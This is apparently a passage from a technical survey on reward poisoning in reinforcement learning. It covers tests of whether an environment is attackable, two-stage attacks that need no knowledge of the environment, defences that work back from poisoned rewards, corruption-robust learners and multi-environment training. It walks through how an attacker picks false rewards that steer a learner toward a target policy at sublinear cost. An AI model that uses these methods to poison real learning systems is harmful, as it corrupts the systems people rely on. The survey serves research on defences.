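$$r_h(s,a)=\phi(s,a)^\top\theta_h,\qquad P_h(s'\mid s,a)=\sum_{i=1}^{d}\phi_i(s,a)\,P_h^{(i)}(s').$$

Here $\theta_h$ contains the reward weights at step $h$ of an episode, and $P_h^{(i)}$ is a distribution over next states for feature $i$. Suppose a story in the news app is 70% local news and 30% gossip. In a linear MDP with those two features, its click rate is $0.7\times 60\%+0.3\times 40\%=54\%$, and the reader's next state follows the local-news pattern with probability 0.7 and the gossip pattern with probability 0.3. Q-values are also linear in the features, so the learner can describe them with only $d$ numbers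 per step. An ordinary table is the special case where each state-action pair has its own feature.

To test whether a target policy $\pi_\dagger$ is attackable, Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues look for false reward weights $\theta_h^\dagger$ that give it the largest possible margin $\epsilon$:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\max_{\epsilon,\,\theta^\dagger}\quad & \epsilon\\
\text{subject to}\quad & Q_h^\dagger(s,\pi_\dagger(s))\ \ge\ Q_h^\dagger(s,a)+\epsilon \quad\text{for every } a\ne\pi_\dagger(s),\\
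& \phi(s,\pi_\dagger(s))^\top\theta_h^\dagger=\phi(s,\pi_\dagger(s))^\top\theta_h,\\
& \lVert\theta_h^\dagger\rVert_2\le\sqrt d .
\end{aligned}
$$

$Q_h^\dagger$ is the Q-value under the false rewards if the learner follows the target policy after step $h$. The inequality between Q-values makes the target action better than every alternative by at least $\epsilon$. The equation keeps the target action's reward at its true value, so the attacker changes no rewards when the learner takes that action. Both conditions apply at every step, but only in states that the target policy sometimes reaches. Limiting the weight vector's length to $\sqrt d$ keeps the false rewards bounded.

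The Q-values are linear in the false weights, so this is a convex problem that standard software can solve when there are finitely many states and actions. The environment is attackable with respect to the target policy if and only if the largest margin, $\epsilon^*$, is positive. If $\epsilon^*$ is zero, the target policy can only tie with some alternative, and the learner can choose that alternative without regret.

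Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues report that the two-room example has $\epsilon^*=-0.1$, but this value holds only if false rewards stay between 0 and 1. The program's own limit is looser, because with four state-action pairs it allows a weight vector of length up to 2. That is enough to give moving a false reward of −1 and make the attack succeed. Anyone applying the test therefore has to use the limits of the actual reward channel. The paper says its proof also works with a limit on the change to each reward instead of the limit on the vector's length, which connects the test to the per-step thresholds for Q-learning.

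### Why the margin decides the outcome

If $\epsilon^*$ is positive, the attacker reports the false reward $\phi(s,a)^\top\theta_h^\dagger$ whenever the learner departs from the target policy or enters a state that the target policy never visits. Otherwise the attacker reports the true reward, which equals the false one on average. The learner therefore faces a consistent environment in which the target policy is best by at least $\epsilon^*$. As in the earlier attacks, the number of departures is at most the regret divided by $\epsilon^*$, so the total cost is sublinear.

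To prove the opposite direction, Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues need a no-regret learner that resists the attack, and they choose LSVI-UCB. It estimates the Q-value weights by regression and adds a bonus for features that are rare in its data. Suppose a sublinear attack made this learner follow the target in all but a vanishing share of episodes. Almost all its data would then come from target actions, and the attacker could falsify only a vanishing fraction of it, so the learner's estimates for those actions would approach their true values. The proof shows this by working backwards from the last step of the episode, because each step's estimate depends on the next step's.

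Whenever the learner chooses the target action, that action's estimate plus bonus is at least as high as any other action's. The target's bonus shrinks towards zero, and the other bonuses are never negative. In the limit, the learner's estimates therefore give weights that satisfy the program with a margin of at least zero. If $\epsilon^*$ is negative, no such weights exist, so the attack is impossible. The argument for $\epsilon^*=0$ is much shorter and covers only attacks that use false rewards of the form in the program.

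The proof modifies the resistant learner, although the paper describes it as "vanilla" LSVI-UCB. To satisfy the limit on the weights, the regression has to shrink its estimates towards zero more and more strongly as training continues, whereas the standard version shrinks them with constant strength. The regret bound then grows as $T^{3/4}$ instead of $\sqrt T$, even when nobody attacks.

### One target, and only sublinear attacks

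The test covers one target policy at a time, so an attacker who fails with one policy may succeed with a similar one. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues extend the program to an attacker who would accept any of several actions in each state, as long as all the acceptable policies visit the same states. If they visit different states, the attacker has to test them separately. A designer who wants to rule out harm has to make sure every harmful policy is resistant, because an attacker who only wants the learner to perform badly needs to find just one that isn't.

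Resistance also rules out only attacks whose cost is sublinear. In the two-room example, the attacker could add 0.06 to every reward for staying in the left room. Staying twice would then appear to be worth 0.62, more than the 0.6 from moving. If half of one million episodes start in the left room, these changes add up to about 60,000, and the attacker also has to falsify the rewards for occasional departures. This cost grows linearly with the number of episodes, but an attacker may still be able to make changes of 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1.

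Even with a positive margin, an attack may require a lot of poisoning in a run of realistic length. For example, with a regret of 2,000 and a margin of 0.001, the bound allows two million departures.

### Attacking without knowing the environment

Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues also propose an attack for someone who knows the features and the target policy but not the rewards or transitions. Like Wang and colleagues' attack on linear bandits, it has two stages:

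1. For the first $T_1$ episodes, the attacker replaces the rewards so that the target policy looks best. The attacker looks for weights that favour the features of target actions over those of the alternatives, and uses regression to correct for where each action leads. Once the target's lead is large enough to be statistically reliable, the attacker stops adjusting the false rewards. The learner then mostly follows the target, and the attacker records the true rewards along the way.
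2. The attacker uses these records to estimate how much better each alternative really is, and adds an allowance for error. A second convex program then looks for penalties that outweigh these advantages but leave target actions unpenalised. The attacker applies the penalties for the rest of training, along with small corrections to make up for the invented rewards that target actions received in the first stage.

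The bound on the total cost is roughly

$$H T_1 + d^{3/2}H^{5/2}S\left(\sqrt{T T_1}+\frac{T}{\sqrt{T_1}}\right),$$

where $S$ is the number of states and $H$ the number of steps in an episode. A longer first stage gives better estimates, which reduces the last term, but leaves the learner with more false data to unlearn. Setting $T_1$ to about $\sqrt T$ balances the two and gives a cost of order $T^{3/4}$.

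The constants make this bound useless in practice. With 20 states, 10 features and 10 steps, the factor $d^{3/2}H^{5/2}S$ is 200,000. Because rewards lie between 0 and 1, an attacker can change them by at most 10 in total per episode, so the bound is uninformative until about $1.6\times10^{17}$ episodes, even ignoring logarithmic factors.

The theorem covers only a particular family of optimistic learners that build a model of the environment, not every no-regret learner. The attacker needs a known set of states that the learner never leaves, and enough varied data from those states. Both stages must yield a large enough margin, and suitable corrections must exist. The theorem assumes, but does not prove, a bound on the learner's regret after it has absorbed the false data from the first stage.

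The proof also has a gap. To keep rewards between 0 and 1, the attacker raises any reward that a penalty has made negative to 0. This weakens the penalty, and the proof does not account for this. In the two-room example, the penalty for moving from the left room would have to exceed 1.1, but the reward is only 1. The second program can find such a penalty, yet the attack still fails. The result therefore needs a further condition, such as that no penalty exceeds the reward it reduces.

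If either stage finds no positive margin, the algorithm reports that the environment is not attackable. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues caution that this shows only that their construction failed with the available data, so a different attack might work.

### Predictions and results on simulated tasks

Few realistic tasks are linear MDPs, so Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues used CTRL, which trains neural networks to learn a representation, a set of features under which a task is approximately linear. Training is partly random, so repeated runs on the same task produce different representations, and the test labels some vulnerable and others resistant. For each task, the researchers collected 100 representations with each label and attacked the learner for up to 20,000 episodes. The attacker knew the representation. The researchers obtained target policies by training an agent with a modified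 reward, such as one for running backwards.

They used two measures of success. For the cost, they fitted a straight line to the attacker's cumulative changes over the first 500 episodes and checked whether the later total stayed below it. For behaviour, they checked whether the learner ended up doing roughly what the attacker wanted, such as moving backwards on average. The table gives the share of cases in which each measure agreed with the prediction:

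| Task | Behaviour the attacker wants | Vulnerable: cost below the line | Vulnerable: behaviour appears | Resistant: cost not below the line | Resistant: behaviour does not appear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | Run backwards | 100% | 100% | 94% | 91% |
| MountainCar | Head for the opposite hill | 100% | 98% | 92% | 88% |
| Pendulum | Hold the pendulum at 90 degrees | 100% | 97% | 95% | 93% |
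| FrozenLake (8-by-8 grid) | Fail to reach the goal | 100% | 98% | 100% | 93% |

The predictions were usually right, though the attacker still got the desired behaviour in 7% to 12% of the cases labelled resistant. The theorem concerns long-run costs and requires the learner to follow the target policy almost always, which is much harder to achieve than running backwards on average, so these cases don't contradict it.

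The cost measure is also lenient. An attacker who halved the changes after episode 500 and then kept them constant would stay below the line, even though the cost would still grow linearly. The false rewards came from the same program that made the predictions, so their failure in resistant cases doesn't rule out success by another method. The experiments also included Xu and Singh's attack as a baseline, but the table's figures are for the program-based attack.

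The same HalfCheetah task appears under both labels, so each label describes the task as seen through one set of learned features. A learner with other features might be easier or harder to attack. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues warn that their guarantee may not hold for the original environment, but in their conclusion they claim that the test accurately predicts attack success there.

They also checked how errors in the inputs affect the test, using artificial linear MDPs with 20 states and 5 actions. When $\epsilon^*$ was more than 0.1 away from zero, random noise in the reward weights left the label unchanged in at least 98% of cases. Closer to zero, the label stayed the same in 94% of cases at a noise level of 0.05, but in only 60% at 0.2. Noise in the transition probabilities never changed the label. Noise in the features, which CTRL has to learn, often changed it even at low levels.

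## What can a defender do within a single environment?

A designer can rarely choose an environment for its resistance to poisoning, so the defence usually has to come from the learner. The learner can try to work out what the attacker did and correct for it, or it can use an algorithm that a limited amount of false data cannot mislead, whatever the attacker's goal.

### Working back from the poisoned rewards

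An attacker who changes the rewards as little as possible leaves a trace, because the gap between the false rewards is exactly the margin the attacker needs. A wider gap would require a larger change. In the earlier bandit, where the reward is 1.0 for A and 0.6 for B, the smallest change that puts B ahead by 0.2 (measured as the square root of the sum of squared changes) lowers A to 0.7 and raises B to 0.9.

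*Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning* builds a defence on this trace. The learner is offline and knows the transitions and the whole poisoned reward function. It finds the attacker's target policy by solving the poisoned MDP. It then assumes that the attacker made the smallest change that puts this policy ahead of all others by a margin $\epsilon$, and considers every true reward function that such an attacker could have turned into the poisoned one.

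Suppose the learner in the bandit knows that the margin is 0.2. The true rewards must then be $0.7+\alpha$ for A and $0.9-\alpha$ for B, for some $\alpha\ge 0$. If the learner chooses A with probability $p$, its true average reward is

$$p(0.7+\alpha)+(1-p)(0.9-\alpha)=0.9-0.2p+\alpha(2p-1).$$

If $p$ is below one half, a large $\alpha$ can make this arbitrarily low. Otherwise the worst case is $\alpha=0$, which gives $0.9-0.2p$. This is highest at $p=1/2$, so the learner tosses a coin and earns 0.8 on average, whatever $\alpha$ is. Without the defence it would always choose B and earn 0.6, so the coin toss halves its loss.

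The paper's simplest example has one state and seven actions. Action $a_1$ is truly the best, and the attacker wants the learner to choose $a_4$, with a margin of 1. Suppose the true rewards are those in the first row:

| | $a_1$ | $a_2$ | $a_3$ | $a_4$ | $a_5$ | $a_6$ | $a_7$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 10 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Poisoned reward | 6 | 5 | 3 | 7 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
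| Probability under the defence | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |

The poisoned rewards of $a_1$ and $a_7$ are exactly 1 below that of $a_4$, so the attacker may have lowered either or both. The attacker cannot have changed the reward of $a_2$, which is 2 below. The learner picks at random among $a_1$, $a_4$ and $a_7$ and earns 6.33 on average. The average of their poisoned rewards is also 6.33, because the attacker's changes to the three actions cancel out. An undefended learner would pick $a_4$ and earn 1 instead of its poisoned reward of 7.

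With several states, the learner also has to allow for where each action leads. Let $\psi^\pi(s,a)$ be the share of discounted time that policy $\pi$ spends taking action $a$ in state $s$. A policy's score, which is its discounted average reward per step, is then $\langle\psi^\pi,R\rangle$, where the brackets mean multiplying matching entries and adding up. Let $\Theta$ contain every pair $(s,a)$ whose neighbour policy $\pi_\dagger\{s;a\}$ is exactly $\epsilon$ behind the target policy under the poisoned rewards $\hat R$. The possible true reward functions are

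$$R=\hat R+\sum_{(s,a)\in\Theta}\alpha_{s,a}\big(\psi^{\pi_\dagger\{s;a\}}-\psi^{\pi_\dagger}\big),\qquad \alpha_{s,a}\ge 0,$$

and the defence policy solves

$$\max_\pi\ \langle\psi^\pi,\hat R\rangle\quad\text{subject to}\quad \big\langle\psi^{\pi_\dagger\{s;a\}}-\psi^{\pi_\dagger},\,\psi^\pi\big\rangle\ge 0\ \text{ for every }(s,a)\in\Theta .$$

The constraint serves the same purpose as $p\ge 1/2$ in the bandit, since it ensures that no choice of the $\alpha$s can lower the policy's score. Standard software solved the problem for 100 states in under two seconds.

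The policy's true score is guaranteed to be at least its score under the poisoned rewards, which the learner can calculate. On Rakhsha and colleagues' four-state chain, the defence scored 0.03, compared with −0.42 for the target policy and 0.34 for the best policy. (The paper's caption switches the target policy's true and poisoned scores.)

But the guaranteed score may be low, and in some environments the defence can do worse than the target policy. If actions don't affect the next state, the loss is at most about half what it would be without a defence, plus a term that grows with the margin and the number of states. The paper also proves that no defence can guarantee a fraction much below one half in all such environments.

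### When the margin or the attack is unknown

A learner that is sure it has been attacked can calculate the attack's margin from the data, because the margin equals the smallest gap between the target policy and its neighbours. Unpoisoned rewards also produce a smallest gap, so a learner that is unsure needs a threshold, and treats any smallest gap up to that size as a sign of poisoning.

The news app's click rates are 60% and 40%, so the gap is 0.2. With a threshold of 0.3, the app would treat honest data as poisoned and choose at random, which lowers its click rate from 60% to 50%. With a threshold of 0.1, it would accept the honest data, but it would also accept data from an attacker who used a margin of 0.2. An attacker who knows the threshold can always exceed it by making larger changes.

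The defence also relies on exact ties, which noise can hide. The learner in the experiments treated gaps within 0.0001 of each other as equal. When the researchers added random noise after the attack, the learner failed to detect some of the poisoned actions and its score fell. Raising the tolerance to 0.1 helped with noise, but could lower the score when there was none, because the learner then flagged actions the attacker hadn't changed. An online learner has only noisy estimates of each average reward, so it would face this problem throughout training.

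A wrong assumption about the attack can matter even more. The 2023 version of *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning* finds that the guarantees depend critically on how the attacker measures cost and on whether the learner knows this. For example, Rakhsha and colleagues' online attacker leaves the target action's reward alone, so in the bandit it would lower A to 0.4 and leave B at 0.6. A learner that knew this could conclude only that A's true reward is at least 0.4 and B's is exactly 0.6. It would then get the best worst case by always choosing B, as the attacker wants. Choosing by coin toss would actually earn 0.8 on average, but the learner could be sure of only 0.5.

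### Adjusting the defence over many rounds

In *Online Defense Strategies for Reinforcement Learning Against Adaptive Reward Poisoning*, Nika, Singla and Radanovic (2023) let the defender learn which setting works. Suppose the news app faces a new reward function every day. The attacker picks a margin and the app picks a defence setting, each without seeing the other's choice. The app then receives the poisoned rewards, calculates a policy from them, and finds out that policy's true score at the end of the day. The attacker sees the app's policy and how it chooses its settings, has an unlimited budget, and adapts with a no-regret algorithm of its own.

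The app chooses its settings with Exp3, a bandit algorithm designed for rewards that can change arbitrarily. Exp3 gives each setting a probability and raises the probabilities of those that score well. It divides each score by the probability of choosing that setting, to make up for trying some settings less often than others. Its regret, measured against always using the best single setting, is of order $\sqrt{TD\ln D}$ over $T$ rounds with $D$ settings. Nika and colleagues prove that when the true rewards can change arbitrarily, no defender can improve on the $\sqrt T$ rate, even if it sees the whole true reward function after each round.

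With 20 settings and 10,000 rounds, the formula gives a bound of about 770, compared with a largest possible loss of 10,000. One test was a navigation task with nine states and two actions, which has 512 deterministic policies. A defender that ignored the poisoned rewards and used Exp3 to choose directly among those policies would have a bound of about 5,700. In the test, this defender began to catch up only towards the end of the 10,000 rounds. Regret grew linearly for an undefended learner and for one with a fixed setting of 0.5.

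If the daily reward functions are independent draws from one distribution, a second algorithm achieves lower regret, of order $\log T$ against an attacker with a fixed margin and $T^{1/4}$ or $T^{1/3}$ against certain adaptive attackers. But after every round it needs the true reward function and the attacker's probabilities for each margin, which few defenders would have.

Nika and colleagues also prove that defences which ignore part of the available information can have linear regret. A defender that uses only past true rewards ignores the information in today's poisoned rewards. If readers' tastes change unpredictably overnight, it can lose a fixed amount per day even when nobody attacks. The poisoned rewards alone are not enough either if the attacker can switch between two methods, because two different sets of true rewards may then produce the same poisoned rewards.

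These results measure regret against the best setting of the defence, which may be far from the best policy. In the two-action bandit, even the best setting loses 0.2 per round, so the total loss grows linearly however quickly the defender finds it. Unlike the learners in the earlier sections, the defender also receives a true score after every round through a channel the attacker cannot tamper with.

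### Correcting random errors

False rewards are easier to correct if they arise at random. In *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards*, Wang, Liu and Li (2020) replace each recorded reward with a value that is right on average. Suppose the app's log misses 20% of clicks and records a click in 10% of the cases where there was none. The app can then count each recorded click as $9/7$ and each recorded absence of a click as $-1/7$. On average, a real click counts as $0.8\times 9/7-0.2\times 1/7=1$, and no click counts as $0.1\times 9/7-0.9\times 1/7=0$. This correction fails against an attacker who deletes clicks only on local news, because the same error rates no longer apply to all topics.

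*Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates* (2025) and *Robust Asynchronous Q-Learning under Reward and State Corruption via Batching* (2026) both adapt Q-learning to corrupted data. The 2026 paper allows the false values to be arbitrary, but still assumes that each record is corrupted independently with probability $\varepsilon$. Its learner collects records in batches and averages them with a trimmed mean, which limits the influence of extreme values. Trimming works well if a few ratings on a five-point scale are recorded as −1,000. It helps much less with clicks, because a deleted click looks the same as a genuine 0. An attacker who can corrupt 5% of the records can shift an estimated click rate by up to five percentage points, however much data the learner collects.

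### Learners that tolerate some corruption

Corruption-robust learners work without assumptions about the attacker's target or method. Their regret, measured by the true rewards, is guaranteed to grow only gradually with the total corruption $C$.

If the learner were given a limit on $C$, it could allow for the false rewards. Suppose the false rewards for an action add up to at most 100. They can then shift the average of $n$ observations by at most $100/n$, so the learner adds this amount to its uncertainty. After 1,000 observations the allowance is 0.1. An attacker can still mislead the learner if the allowance is too small, while a larger allowance than necessary makes the learner waste time on bad actions. In practice $C$ is unknown, and much of the research is about how to defend the learner without this information.

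In *Corruption-robust exploration in episodic reinforcement learning*, Lykouris, Simchowitz and colleagues (2019) gave the first such learner for MDPs in which an attacker can corrupt both rewards and transitions. They point out that optimistic learners such as UCB are easy to manipulate. Robust bandit algorithms avoid this by choosing evenly among all actions they haven't ruled out. But in an MDP, that can take exponentially long. If only one sequence of ten left-or-right choices leads to a reward, random choices find it about once in 1,024 episodes.

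Their algorithm runs about $\log T$ learners in layers:

1. Layer $\ell$ keeps the data from roughly one episode in $2^\ell$. If an attacker corrupts 1,000 episodes, layer 10 receives about one of them, and a small allowance is enough to protect it.
2. The lower layers learn faster but are easier to mislead, so each may choose only among the actions that the layer above still considers plausible.
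3. A lower layer's policy may lead to states that the layer above rarely visits. The algorithm therefore sometimes switches to a higher layer partway through an episode, so that this layer can learn about those states too.

The protection is slow because layer 10 receives data from only about one in every 1,000 episodes. If $C$ of the $T$ episodes are corrupted, total regret is about $(1+C)\sqrt T+C^2$, ignoring factors for the number of states, actions and steps.

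Chen, Du and Jamieson (2021), in *Improved Corruption Robust Algorithms for Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, removed the multiplication by $\sqrt T$. They treat every policy as an action in a bandit and never rule one out for good. Each learning epoch is about four times as long as the one before, and the learner tests a policy less often if it looks bad. If early false rewards make a good policy look bad, data from later epochs can correct the mistake. When the attacker corrupts only rewards, regret is about $\sqrt T+C$, where $C$ is now the total size of the changes. Corrupted transitions are more harmful, and the bound includes the square of their total.

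This guarantee requires the attacker to choose each episode's corruption before seeing which policy the learner has picked. If the attacker sees the policy first, random testing no longer hides the learner's choice, and Chen and colleagues use a different algorithm with regret of about $\sqrt T+C^2$. Neither algorithm is practical, because the computation grows with the number of policies, which is about a trillion with four states, two actions and ten steps.

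*A Model Selection Approach for Corruption Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Dann and Zimmert, 2021) gives an efficient algorithm whose regret is about $\sqrt T+C$ even when the attacker also changes transitions. The algorithm runs several copies of a learner that needs an upper bound on $C$, and gives each copy a different guess. The guesses double from $\sqrt T$, since smaller ones would not improve a regret bound that already contains $\sqrt T$. Copies with higher guesses run less often, so they are exposed to a smaller share of the corruption and can allow for less of it. If the copy with the lowest guess does clearly worse than one with a higher guess, the algorithm drops the lowest guess and starts again.

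Wei and colleagues' bound matches a known lower bound in its dependence on $T$ and $C$. Their results are weaker for learners that use features instead of tables. For linear MDPs, their efficient algorithm has regret of about $\sqrt{(1+C)T}$, and they reach $\sqrt T+C$ only with an inefficient one. With a million episodes and $C=1{,}000$, the regret is about 32,000 for the efficient algorithm and 2,000 for the inefficient one.

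### What the bounds imply

The table gives the bounds for tabular MDPs after a million episodes, with each episode's total reward between 0 and 1. It leaves out constants, logarithms and the size of the environment, and counts each corrupted episode as 1 unit of corruption. A bound above a million is no guarantee, since no learner can lose more reward than that.

| Total corruption | Lykouris and colleagues: $(1+C)\sqrt T+C^2$ | Chen and colleagues, attacker sees the action first: $\sqrt T+C^2$ | Wei and colleagues: $\sqrt T+C$ |
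|---|---|---|---|
| $C=10$ | 11,100 | 1,100 | 1,010 |
| $C=\sqrt T=1{,}000$ | No guarantee | No guarantee | 2,000 |
| $C=T/10=100{,}000$ | No guarantee | No guarantee | 101,000 |

If $C$ stays constant as training gets longer, all three bounds guarantee that the average loss per episode tends to zero. If $C$ grows as $\sqrt T$, only Wei and colleagues' bound still guarantees this. If $C$ is a fixed fraction of $T$, none of them does.

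In general, no algorithm can guarantee finding the best choice from poisoned rewards in a single environment. Suppose readers of a news app click on local news 60% of the time and on gossip 55%, and an attacker makes the rate for local news look like 50%, a corruption of 0.1 per display. The app then sees the same data as it would if the rate really were 50%. Any learner that correctly chooses gossip when the 50% rate is real will also choose it when the rate is poisoned, and lose five clicks in every hundred displays.

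Results from 2026 sharpen the picture for particular settings. In *Policy Optimization Achieves Data-Dependent Regret Bounds in MDPs with Unknown Transitions* (2026), regret under corrupted losses is about $U+\sqrt{UC}$ plus a smaller term, where

$$U=\frac{H^2S^4A\log^2 T}{\Delta_{\min}}$$

and $\Delta_{\min}$ is the smallest gap between the best action and another. For large $C$ this grows much more slowly than $C$ itself. However, bounds of this kind usually measure regret by the corrupted rewards. When Wei and colleagues list an earlier bound of the same form, they convert it to true rewards, and the term in $C$ comes back. The constants are also large. With four states, two actions, ten steps and a gap of 0.1, $U$ alone is about 98 million after a million episodes, while the largest possible loss is 10 million.

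A square-root dependence on corruption isn't always achievable, either. *Best-of-Both-Worlds FTRL for Linear Bandits* (2026) constructs bandits with a continuous range of actions, in which the actions close to the best one are almost as good. When the corruption $C$ is of order $\sqrt T$, regret in one of these bandits must be at least of order $C^{2/3}$. In others, the exponent can be made arbitrarily close to 1.

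Corruption bounds are also weak against an attacker who makes a few large changes in every episode. Schlisselberg and colleagues note that the best known bounds become linear in the number of episodes if the attacker controls the transitions at just one step of each. Their alternative assumes that the learner knows which steps are vulnerable, and its bound doesn't depend on how large the changes are. If the vulnerable steps are consecutive, regret over $K$ episodes is about $H\sqrt{K(SA)^{\Lambda+1}}$, where $\Lambda$ is the number of such steps. With 20 states ($S$), five actions ($A$), ten steps per episode ($H$) and a million episodes, the bound is about a million for one vulnerable step and 10 million for two. Regret can't exceed 10 million in this example, so the second bound guarantees nothing. This approach doesn't help against false rewards, because it treats every observed loss as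 real.

### Why cheap attacks still succeed

Wei and colleagues' bound at first seems to contradict the attacks whose total change to the rewards is sublinear in $T$. In the two-action bandit, the attack that lowered only A's reward changed the rewards by at most 6,000 in total over a million steps, yet the owner lost at least 396,000. A regret bound of $\sqrt T+C$ with $C=6{,}000$ would limit the loss to about 7,000.

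The two literatures use different measures of corruption. Attack cost includes only the changes to rewards that the learner receives. Wei and colleagues count the largest change to any action's reward in each round, whether or not the learner takes that action. The reduction of 0.6 in A's reward applies at every step, so by their measure $C=0.6\times 1{,}000{,}000=600{,}000$, and a loss of 396,000 is well within the bound.

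If the attacker sees the action before choosing whether to corrupt the reward, it can corrupt rewards only when the learner tries A. $C$ is then at most 6,000 by either measure. Wei and colleagues' guarantee doesn't cover this attacker, because their model assumes the attacker chooses each round's corruption based only on earlier rounds. Chen and colleagues' bound for an attacker who sees the action does cover it, but that bound depends on $C^2$, which can be as large as 36 million.

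A better algorithm could not close this gap, because the learner cannot distinguish the poisoned bandit from an unpoisoned one in which A gives a reward of 0.4 and B gives 0.6. Any learner with low regret in unpoisoned bandits, robust or not, therefore rarely takes A here.

Many realistic attackers see the learner's action before they change the reward. For example, malware that deletes clicks on local news and a bot that clicks on gossip both act after the app has shown the story. Against such attackers, a robust learner can keep its regret low as long as the total change to the rewards stays well below $\sqrt T$. If the total change is larger, the defender needs information that the attacker cannot falsify, such as the true daily scores in Nika and colleagues' model.

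## How is training in several environments meant to stop reward poisoning?

Training in several environments could give a learner evidence that the attacker has not falsified. If someone deletes clicks in one city's edition of the news app, the editions in other cities still record what readers like. Bouhaddi and Adi (2023) apply this idea in *Multi-Environment Training Against Reward Poisoning Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Their learner averages what it learns across environments and treats an unusually large spread in rewards between them as a sign of poisoning.

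Researchers trained agents in varied environments before this proposal. A robot controller trained in a single simulator may come to depend on that simulator's exact friction or lighting. In domain randomisation, engineers vary such details between episodes so that the real world looks like one more variation. Researchers also train game-playing agents on many levels and test them on new ones. Both practices are meant to improve generalisation, in settings where nobody is tampering with the rewards. Bouhaddi and Adi also hope for better generalisation, but they vary the environments mainly to dilute false rewards.

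### The attacker they have in mind

The attacker sits between the environment and an agent that uses deep Q-learning. It knows the MDP and the learning algorithm, but not the outcome of future random draws. At every step it sees the agent's policy network, the state, the action, the next state and the reward. This makes it a fully white-box attacker, although Bouhaddi and Adi state a focus on black-box attacks in their review of earlier work. They choose such a strong attacker because they want a defence that holds in the worst case.

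The target policy $\pi_\dagger$ is partial, as Zhang and colleagues' can be. It prescribes the attacker's action $a_\dagger$ in a set of target states $S_\dagger$ and leaves the agent's own policy $\pi_\theta$ alone everywhere else:

$$\pi_\dagger(s)=\begin{cases}a_\dagger & \text{if } s\in S_\dagger\\ \pi_\theta(s) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

In the news app, the attacker might want readers who have just opened it to see gossip, but might not care what happens later in the visit.

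The attacker then looks for the smallest changes $\delta_t$ to the rewards $r_t$ that satisfy three conditions:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\min_{\delta}\quad & d(r_t,\,r_t+\delta_t)\\
\text{subject to}\quad & \rho^{\pi_\dagger}\ge\rho^{\pi}\quad\text{for every other deterministic policy }\pi,\\
& |\delta_t|\le\Delta^t\quad\text{for every step }t,\\
& \textstyle\sum_t \mathbf 1[Q_t\notin Q_\dagger]\le\upsilon .
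\end{aligned}
$$

Here $d$ is the Euclidean distance, $\rho^\pi$ is the score of policy $\pi$, and $Q_\dagger$ is the set of Q-tables that produce the target policy. The first condition makes the target policy optimal, as in Rakhsha and colleagues' attack, but without their margin, so a mere tie would satisfy it. The second condition is the per-step limit. (The paper's text gives it with the absolute value, but its formula leaves this out, which would allow penalties of any size.)

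The third condition is harder to interpret. Bouhaddi and Adi introduce $\upsilon$ as a limit on how often the attacker manipulates rewards, but the formula counts the steps on which the agent's Q-values don't match the target, which is how Zhang and colleagues measure cost. This count leaves out any manipulation while the Q-values match the target, so the formula doesn't rule out frequent manipulation.

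The attacker's problem also includes only one environment and neither of the two defence rules. The attacker knows everything about the learner but plans as if the learner had no defence. In McMahan and colleagues' game, the attacker instead picks its best response after the victim has committed to a defence. A claim about the worst case needs an attacker that responds to the defence in this way.

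### Averaging the Q-values

The defence starts from a set of environments $e_1,\dots,e_n$, each of them an MDP, and a probability $\mu_i$ for each. It has four steps:

1. The agent draws an environment at random, choosing $e_i$ with probability $\mu_i$, and interacts with it.
2. From this experience it learns Q-values $Q_i$ for that environment.
3. It combines the Q-values from all the environments into a weighted average, $Q_w(s,a)=\sum_i \mu_i\,Q_i(s,a)$.
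4. In each state it takes the action with the highest average, $\pi_{\text{avg}}(s)=\arg\max_a Q_w(s,a)$.

The sum makes sense only if all the environments have the same states and actions. The probability $\mu_i$ sets both how often the agent visits an environment and how much that environment counts in the sum. The agent's estimates for a rarely visited environment are therefore poor, but they have little influence on the sum.

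Suppose the news app has editions in three cities, each with probability 1/3, and ignore later rewards, so that the Q-values are just click rates. Readers click on local news 58%, 60% and 62% of the time, and on gossip 40% of the time in every city. An attacker deletes half the clicks on local news in the second city, so the rate there falls to 30%. An app trained only in that city would switch to gossip. But the average for local news across the three cities falls only from 60% to 50%, still above gossip's 40%, so the combined policy shows local news in all three.

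Bouhaddi and Adi give no formula for how much protection this provides, but a simple bound follows from the earlier result that changes of at most $\Delta$ per reward shift Q-values by at most $\Delta/(1-\gamma)$. If the attacker poisons only environment $j$, then

$$|\text{change in } Q_w(s,a)|\ \le\ \mu_j\,\frac{\Delta}{1-\gamma}.$$

With $\gamma=0.9$ and $\Delta=0.1$, an attacker can shift the Q-values of one environment by up to 1. If that environment is one of ten that are equally likely, the average shifts by at most 0.1. The protection is proportional to the total weight of the environments that the attacker cannot reach.

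The paper mentions two other averages. One is a weighted policy, $\pi_w=\sum_i\mu_i\pi_i$, which mixes the policies learned in the separate environments. In the example it would show gossip a third of the time, because the poisoned city's policy keeps its full weight. The other is an average of rewards, which is how the conclusion describes the method. Only the average of Q-values leads to a rule for choosing actions, so Bouhaddi and Adi probably intend the agent to use that one.

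Averaging Q-values can go wrong even when nobody attacks. Suppose two environments are equally likely, and an action leads to a junction where a prize of 10 lies to the left in one and to the right in the other. Ordinary Q-learning calculates the Q-values for each environment as if the agent will turn towards the prize, so the discounted value of going to the junction is $0.9\times 10=9$ in both, and the average is also 9. But the combined policy doesn't depend on which environment the agent is in, so it finds the prize only half the time, and going to the junction is worth 4.5. If another action is always worth 7, the averaging rule makes the agent lose 2.5 on average by choosing the junction. The error disappears if the same later actions are best in every environment.

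To keep separate Q-values, a deep learner needs a network for each environment, or one network that also receives the environment's identity as an input. The training data is also split, so a million steps over ten environments leave about 100,000 for each. Bouhaddi and Adi call their approach lightweight and say it needs few changes to existing training code, but they don't measure its running time. In *Trustworthy AI-Driven Dynamic Hybrid RIS*, Tashman and Cherkaoui (2026), who work on wireless networks, object that existing defences often need heavy computation or access to several environments. Their defence clips rewards and filters out statistical anomalies, which a learner can do in one environment.

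In a simulator, a designer can generate as many training environments as needed. Several environments are harder to arrange for a system that learns from the real world. A news app with a single audience, for example, would have to divide its readers into groups or add simulated readers, whose clicks may not resemble real ones.

### Comparing the spread of rewards

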